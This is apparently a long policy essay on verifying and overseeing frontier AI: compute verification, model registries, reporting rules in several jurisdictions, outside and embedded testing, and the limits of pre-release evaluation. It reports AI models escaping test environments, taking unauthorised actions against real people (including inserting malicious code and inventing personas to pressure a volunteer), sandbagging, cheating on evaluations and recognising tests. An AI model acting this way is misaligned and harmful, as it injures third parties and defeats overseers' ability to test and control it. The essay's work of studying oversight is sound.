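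A permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips in the same building. Arms control has dealt with similar problems. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI has no comparable methods yet.

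Examining the weights, training data and settings would show what a training run was, but it could also give away what the inspected country most wants to protect. Unlike a missile, a model can be taken by an inspector, who only has to copy the weights. The training data and settings would show a rival how to build the next one. In Shavit's design, inspectors therefore see only hashes until the developer loads the transcript into the trusted cluster. The cluster is then the weak point, because both countries must believe that its chips contain nothing hidden. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can establish this against a highly capable opponent. In their design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, and the developer can see every hash that goes to the inspectors. But someone still has to examine the underlying data somewhere, and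 they leave that facility to others.

Until the hardware exists, states would have to rely largely on people. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, three of which are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. These need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Baker and colleagues would combine them with chip monitoring, so that a violator would have to defeat several independent checks.

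They could also reveal work that needs few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Chip inspections would not detect experiments that small, but the researchers who run them know about them. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering them and their families asylum. Scher also draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal, though no member has ever done so.

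## Registering models and reporting to regulators

Chip logs and inspections are meant to catch developers who hide what they train. Most companies that build frontier models don't hide this, so a government can learn a good deal by requiring them to report it. The deadline matters because a report filed when the model is finished comes too late to affect how the company trained or protected it.

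Under a notification rule, a company tells an authority about a model and carries on without waiting for a reply. Registration adds an official record that the company must keep up to date, and licensing lets the authority refuse permission. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a detailed design for such a record, also distinguishes licences from mandatory standards. A licence determines in advance who may do something, while a regulator may enforce a standard only after the product is on sale.

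If the law forbids anyone to use an unregistered model, and officials can remove a model from the register, registration starts to work like a licence. A useful test for telling the two apart is whether an official may reject a complete and truthful form.

A hypothetical example makes the rules easier to compare. An American company with several billion dollars in revenue approves a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 15 May. The run starts on 1 September on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. It finishes at the end of October. The company uses the model internally over the winter and releases it on 1 March.

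### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly rule

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

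The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defence. The department therefore had to present the reports as a study of the defence industry. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that the defence industry will need to build such models into its products, so the government needs to know how many exist and whether they are reliable and secure.

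On 26 January 2024, the department began with a survey that companies had to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot. That September, the bureau proposed to make the reports quarterly.

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run above the order's threshold that it planned for the next six months. The company in the example would have sent its first notice on 15 July, 48 days before training began. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, the security of the training process, who owned and held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results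 of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up question. If officials had sent their questions promptly, the government could have had a full set of answers by mid-August.

A company that approved a run on 16 July and started it on 1 August would not have had to report it until 15 October, by which time the run could be over. This gap was probably small in practice, because companies reserve chips for such runs well in advance. Foreign developers were a bigger omission, since the rule covered only American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and individuals in the United States. A French company renting an American data centre would apparently not have had to report its run, although the data centre's owner would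 have had to report the cluster.

The bureau thought that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, were above the thresholds. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to file reports. By October, companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The bureau had noted in September that all or virtually all models in use fell below the training threshold,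 so the test results presumably came mostly from models too small to have triggered the reporting duty.

What officials did with the reports is much less clear. The Commerce Department's announcement mentions no decision based on them. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Aaron Holmes filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the reports of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other reporting company. The request, published as *AI disclosures*, was due for a response by 20 August 2024 and is marked "Awaiting Response". Holmes sent it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a different part of the Commerce Department from the bureau that ran the survey, so it may have gone unanswered because it went to the wrong office.

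The proposal also relied on companies to report unfavorable information about themselves. In its comments on the rule, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report dangers independently of their employers. It also asked for a registry of large concentrations of advanced chips in the United States, which the bureau could have compared with the companies' notices.

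President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, just under a year after the survey. Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war* notes that the bureau had not issued a final rule by then, and IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results stopped that day. The episode shows that American developers will answer such questions when the government compels them. It provides very little evidence about whether the answers would have helped officials prevent harm, because the order ended before the release of any model known to have passed its general threshold.

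### Notifying the European Commission

The EU has an equivalent duty in force. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the compute threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (quoted in DATUREX, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The duty also applies to foreign companies that supply the European market.

The second half of that deadline matters most for large runs. The company in the example knows on 15 May that its run will use twenty times the EU threshold, so its notice is due by 29 May, three months before training starts. If it could wait until the run passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would happen on the third day, the notice would be due around 17 September, when the run would be less than a third complete. A company might argue that it doesn't "know" the outcome of a run it could still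 cancel, but the Commission would still be notified well before the model was finished.

The notice can be fairly brief, because it only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A regulator learns from it that a large model is coming and who is making it, but not what the model can do, which the developer may not know yet either.

A developer that thinks its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk can include arguments in its notice to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. The developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, but it must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait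 another six months before asking again. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* sets out these steps. After six months, the developer may care more about the model's successor.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public would learn from the list that the example company's model is in the category, but would not see the notice.

Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal questions three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

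Notifying regulators about a model doesn't guarantee that they will hear promptly when something goes wrong with it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is fair, although prompt incident reports would have helped more here than notice of training.

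### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. The company in the example does not have to tell the state before it trains a model. When it releases the model on 1 March, it must publish a report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role outside evaluators played in them. It must also publish its framework for managing such risks. The company sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, so officials might learn something about the model over the winter, though not necessarily its name or size. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority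 within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows much of the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, identifying themselves but not registering each model. State officials will therefore know whom to call about the example company's model, but may not know in September that the company is training it.

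In China, the duty depends on a service's public reach rather than the compute behind it. Rules from 2023 apply to generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A company does not have to file for a very large model that only its own staff use, but it may have to file for a small chatbot with a large audience. The algorithm registry dates from 2021. According to McKernon and colleagues, it contains basic data, such as the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment, and providers must submit this data within ten days of publication.

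This makes the Chinese system a poor way to track frontier training, which was never its purpose. McKernon and colleagues think the registry is mainly meant to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. Carvao treats the system as a form of pre-release review that mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control. Where a company cannot open its service until officials have accepted the assessment, the filing is in effect a licence.

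The table shows the example model under each system, assuming all of them apply. The registry in the last row is a proposal from 2023.

| System | First filing that covers the model | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarterly rule (never finalised) | 15 July, before training | Bureau of Industry and Security | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 29 May, or mid-September on a looser reading | European Commission | The model's place on a list |
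| California's SB 53 | 1 March, apart from internal-use summaries | The public; the summaries go to the state | A report on the model and the company's risk framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 March, though the developer is already on file | The public; the developer's statement goes to the state | Much the same as in California |
| China's 2023 rules | Around public launch, if the company offers the model there | Cyberspace Administration of China | Not the assessment itself |
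| Proposed national registry | Before 1 March | A secure federal office | Only what the government chooses to share |

### The case for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the proposal in the last row about three and a half months before Order 14110. Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. The three begin by observing that policymakers know only what companies have chosen to disclose about these models. Even the companies can only guess what their rivals have.

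Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry that would cover models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Developers would have to give a government office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office could be part of the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security Department. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing law might let the government begin without Congress, and Order 14110 soon did something similar.

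The proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would help enforce this rule, because a bank or hospital would ask for proof of registration before buying access to a model. A developer that filed a deceptive description could lose its registration and, as a result, all its law-abiding customers.

Other industries have long had registration requirements. McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, point out that a registering company names someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that people can sue it. Food producers that supply the American market register their addresses and the kinds of food they handle. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens give the government far more information, including who has access to the pathogens, and the government inspects the laboratories and checks the backgrounds of key staff.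 Asking for a form that describes a frontier model seems modest by comparison.

The 2024 design would have developers report more than the original did: the compute used, the chips, the model's architecture, their security standards, test results and a summary of how they monitor the model after release. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Officials could use the entries to work out which models a new rule would cover, and would know whom to contact in an emergency. Running the registry would also give the government staff who understand the subject, which may be one of the larger benefits.

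Hadfield and colleagues also expect a registry to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, so that law enforcement can look more closely at those who don't register. But a registry lists only developers who complied. To find the others, officials need a second list, such as chip purchases or compute providers' records of their largest customers, and have to check it for names missing from the registry.

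The registration deadline is another weakness. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The original proposal would forbid anyone to "deploy" an unregistered model, which might not cover in-house use. The abandoned quarterly rule was stronger than either on this point because it covered training plans.

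### Cost, theft and the road to licensing

Registration would be cheap for the largest companies. The bureau estimated that answering a comparable set of questions would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that is $2.5 million a year, while renting the chips for the example run costs about $250 million. McKernon and colleagues propose asking mostly for information that developers already have. Developers could also group similar models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable members.

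Cost becomes a stronger objection if the threshold stays fixed while more companies pass it. Two updates a year would burden a start-up without a compliance department more than Google. Companies also face a different form in each jurisdiction, and McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations. That would be hard with the present systems, because a European notice about compute would not help a Chinese official judge how a chatbot might affect public opinion.

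A registry would also be a target for theft, because it would gather descriptions of how every leading developer trains its models. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that such details could help a less careful group build a powerful model, or push rivals to race. Under the original proposal, the weights and training data would never leave the developer, so someone who broke into the registry could not steal a model, which would be the worst case. But the 2024 design also asks developers to describe the security around their most important assets, and those descriptions could help a thief get past it. Officials could read them at the company and keep them out of the central database, though this would be less convenient.

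The proposals partly support critics who see registration as a step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and recommend against attaching licences or mandatory standards to it, because nobody yet knows which safety measures work well enough to require. But they also list licensing, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches among the measures a registry would make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. Registration and licensing can coexist, as they do in the EU's chemicals law. Companies register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and need special authorisation only for those of high concern.

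The reply is that a government would still have to decide to introduce licences, and could do so without a registry, though it would know less about what it was licensing. This argument is persuasive as long as the registry's own rules leave officials no discretion. The main concern is the power to de-register a developer, because a vague standard for "inadequate" disclosure would let an official block a model over a paperwork dispute. A right of appeal and a fixed deadline for decisions would limit this risk. Carvao asks for both in government testing of models, for the same reason.

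### Open weights and derivatives

A registry works best when one company controls the model and sells access to it. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people may release hundreds of modified versions, some without knowing the registry exists, and users have no seller to ask for proof of registration.

Registering an original open-weight model is still feasible, because its developer used a great deal of compute to train it. McKernon and colleagues would record whether a model's weights are open, and their grouping of models into families could spare the developer a separate entry for each of its own minor variants. Versions made by other people are harder to register. Requiring an entry from everyone who fine-tunes a model would fill the registry with hobbyists, but without any requirement, a version with its safeguards removed could circulate under the original's entry despite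 behaving quite differently. The EU makes modifiers responsible once they use a third of the original compute, which excludes hobbyists but also misses people who only remove safeguards, since that takes far less compute.

The ban on using unregistered models would give American companies a reason to avoid a foreign open model whose developer refused to register, but it would not stop someone from running the model privately. Officials can use a registry to learn where an open model came from and what its developer knew about it at release. They would need incident reports or their own tests to learn what happened to it afterwards.

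*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a separate model. New York's filing already works this way. The approach suits a company that releases a new version every few weeks, but a list of companies doesn't show which models exist, so a regulator still has to ask the companies what they are training.

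## Giving outside testers access to an unreleased model

A register contains only what a developer chose to report about its model. Outsiders have to test the model to find out whether it can do more than was reported, and how much they learn depends on how much of the model the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

In many tests of leading models, outsiders can only send questions and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough to judge a model properly, and that testers should also be able to examine and retrain the model itself and see how the company built and tested it. The table breaks access into finer levels.

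| Access | What a tester can establish | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model can do a task, and how well its safeguards hold up against an ordinary user | News of the model leaks, or someone trains a rival model on its answers |
| Queries with visible reasoning | How the model reached an answer, and sometimes whether it cheated or suspected a test | The reasoning is even better material for training a rival |
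| Safeguards-off model | What the model can do for someone who gets past its refusals and filters | A stolen login gives a criminal an unrestricted model, and the test itself can do damage |
| Fine-tuning | How much more the model can do after a little extra training | A tester could train a harmful version |
| Weights and internal activity | Where the safeguards fail under the strongest attacks, and what happens inside the model when it misbehaves | Someone copies the whole model |
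| Documents and staff | How the company trained and tested the model, and how it monitors its use | Trade secrets reach a rival |

A company can combine these in any way it likes, for example by opening its files to testers who never touch the weights.

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access mainly because it lets testers rely less on guessing to find weaknesses. A tester with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a tester who sees only the answers has to try one prompt after another. Developers worry that the weights will leak, but testers can use them without taking a copy away. They can run their calculations remotely on the company's servers or work in a guarded room on its premises, and sign a confidentiality agreement in either case.

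*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It says auditors need at least the ability to query a model, which carries less risk than deeper access and works the same way on any model, and it leaves open which audits need more. This is a sensible starting point, but the paper also claims that the results of such tests are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is hard to defend now that models can often recognise a test.

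The best evidence for allowing fine-tuning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs worse than it could. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another tried ten methods of identifying them, none of which was reliable. The sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well enough to fool testers who saw only their answers. However, a short round of fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full ability. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it can't show which models were, but it gives testers a better idea of what a model can do.

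### From agreement to report

American and British officials have needed developers' consent to test unreleased models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing centre in the Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements to the companies.

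The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that the two older agreements had been "renegotiated" to fit the administration's AI plan. According to the Commerce Department, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It runs unclassified tests, mainly of cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the National Security Agency handles a separate classified process.

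UK AISI began in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It has concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best ones available. It also has to agree with the developer on which version of a model to test. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model, including the American and British institutes, had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Having both helps because early checkpoints give testers more time and launch candidates are closer to what the public will use.

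Testers also need somewhere safe to run the model. UK AISI uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers that isolate the model from the institute's other systems. As a trusted partner, the institute can switch off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Until the summer of 2026, it gave models open internet access in its cyber tests because a human attacker would have it.

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had worked on a hacking exercise in 122 runs, and in ten of those runs they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer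 into accepting it. The volunteer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real harm.

Models went out of bounds in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate was much higher for Mythos 5. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, compared with one of the remaining 79. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. UK AISI had also made the behaviour more likely. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, and nobody had told the models to leave real people alone. Still, some runs went wrong even though the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

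UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing live monitoring of the runs. Irregular, a private testing company, had a similar accident with OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the test environment was supposed to be offline but was misconfigured, and the model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Testing models with their safeguards off therefore puts some of the security risk on third parties, who have no say in the agreement between tester and developer.

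The tests range from written questions to exercises that last for days. For cyberattacks, UK AISI uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Testers allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

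Developers usually hear the results first and can act on them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later found two previously unknown security flaws in it. CAISI could combine them with another attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Such fixes are probably the most dependable benefit of government testing, because a company has a strong reason to remove flaws that someone else might exploit.

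The public may learn much less. At one point UK AISI had published only two detailed evaluations, according to Raconteur, although it had evaluated 22 models that it did not name. It recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break those models' safeguards, or about one for every 29 attempts, and every model's safeguards failed at least sometimes. A customer could learn from this that none of these models was safe from misuse, but not which was worst. UK AISI has since published more results for named models. In the United States, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use under its new agreements, so even a published pass might be hard to interpret.

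### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published an unusually detailed account of a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

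The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network where UK AISI planted a way in for models to find. Zero Energy has much stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find an unintended weakness. The models worked without human help, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

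A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so the perfect score doesn't show that this model always succeeds. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at this price. At the median cost, all 12 runs total only about $2,000, so the expensive part of the test was the five months of preparation.

Constantin reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model within about a week, and the results became public roughly two weeks after that. GPT-6 Astra was already in public use by October, so its test on this range may well have come after its release.

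UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the result doesn't reflect how the models perform for the public, because the safeguards were disabled. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. In a real company, security staff would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's activity. The obvious next step is to test how much difference that would make.

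UK AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for the strictest precautions. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Performance on Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but much less relevant to the first, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

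Irregular came closer to testing the first by giving GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the three lower levels. Scores therefore doubled or quadrupled, whereas the other test showed a jump from no successes to complete success. Both results can be right, because a range that counts only complete break-ins can make a moderate improvement look dramatic if the older model was already close to succeeding.

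UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to beat the range. Now that two models have beaten it every time, it can only show which is more capable by how quickly and cheaply they finish.

### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who gets a finished model for four days can't learn how the company used it in the preceding months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the final version could not have prevented incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo proposes putting outside evaluators inside the company, with the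 same access as employees.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside testers access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it said it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

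Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators station in large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners work for the state and banks can't turn them away, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, in November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Testing a finished model could not have produced this estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

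OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring, and how well its models are aligned with their intended goals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

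*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, reviewing how the company tests its models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task). They can use a handful of models, at least one of which is internal-only, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also get a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

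Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Three of these four questions would be very hard to answer from outside OpenAI. UK AISI has done a little of this work by attacking the monitors that companies use on their own models, but it also needed the companies' cooperation.

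Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve individual Transluce staff and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it can complain to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a reasonable procedure for a voluntary pilot, but everyone Transluce can complain to is connected with OpenAI.

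The biggest difference from METR's position at Anthropic concerns publication. Transluce controls its report and may say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions, and Apollo may likewise explain the conditions and limits of its work. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. Those results will go to the board committee but not to the public, which has no other source of information about these models. The published terms don't list a regulator as a recipient either.

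Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems fair. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

### What testing before release misses

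*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failed test proves much less than a successful one. It adds that testers can use a model's score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions to predict its score on similar questions, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to a different setting.

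Test results depend partly on how hard the testers try. Most tests limit how much text, measured in tokens, a model may produce, and UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable models appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast frontier models seem to be improving. Its own limits vary widely. When it estimated how long a cyber task models can complete on their own, it allowed 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the maximum on The Last Ones. Results also depend on what OpenAI calls the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. A model that fails with a poor harness and a low token limit may succeed for a customer who has better software and can pay for more tokens.

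Models can also learn a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in one of its sealed test environments and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows this much could behave well because it recognises the test. The July incident with Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because UK AISI couldn't establish when the model realised that its targets were real, or how far it believed they were part of the exercise.

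Cheating, unlike sandbagging, makes a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score can therefore be too high or too low, and testers need to read what the model did, preferably including its reasoning, before they trust it. This takes a lot of reading when there are hundreds of runs, each lasting hours.

Short testing periods make all of this worse. UK AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Twelve runs of median length, done one after another, would have taken almost eight days, so many must have overlapped. A median-length run of GPT-6 Astra would have taken nearly half of a four-day window. If testers discover a mistake on the third day, such as the setup error in this test, they have little chance to correct it and repeat the runs before the model goes on sale.

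Even a careful test result may not apply to the model customers get, because developers often keep training a model after it is tested. When UK AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the success rate rose from three in ten to six in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, this could be luck, since a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time if both versions were equally good. But the later version also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely.

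A test result also goes out of date as new models appear. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After a year, frontier models could complete tasks nearly three times as long at the slower rate and almost six times as long at the faster one. CAISI's agreements also allow tests after release, so it could test each new version customers receive if the developer tells it when the model changes.

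## How the United States reviews models before release

CAISI's agreements let it test models before release, but officials were not blocking releases when more companies signed up in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that describes the review of new models as voluntary. By the end of the month, the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

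### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that political infighting delayed Executive Order 14409 for weeks. The dispute was over how restrictive and how mandatory the review should be. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. In May the White House wanted access 90 days before a model went public, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. The order Trump signed on 2 June makes the review voluntary and limits the government's advance access to 30 days.

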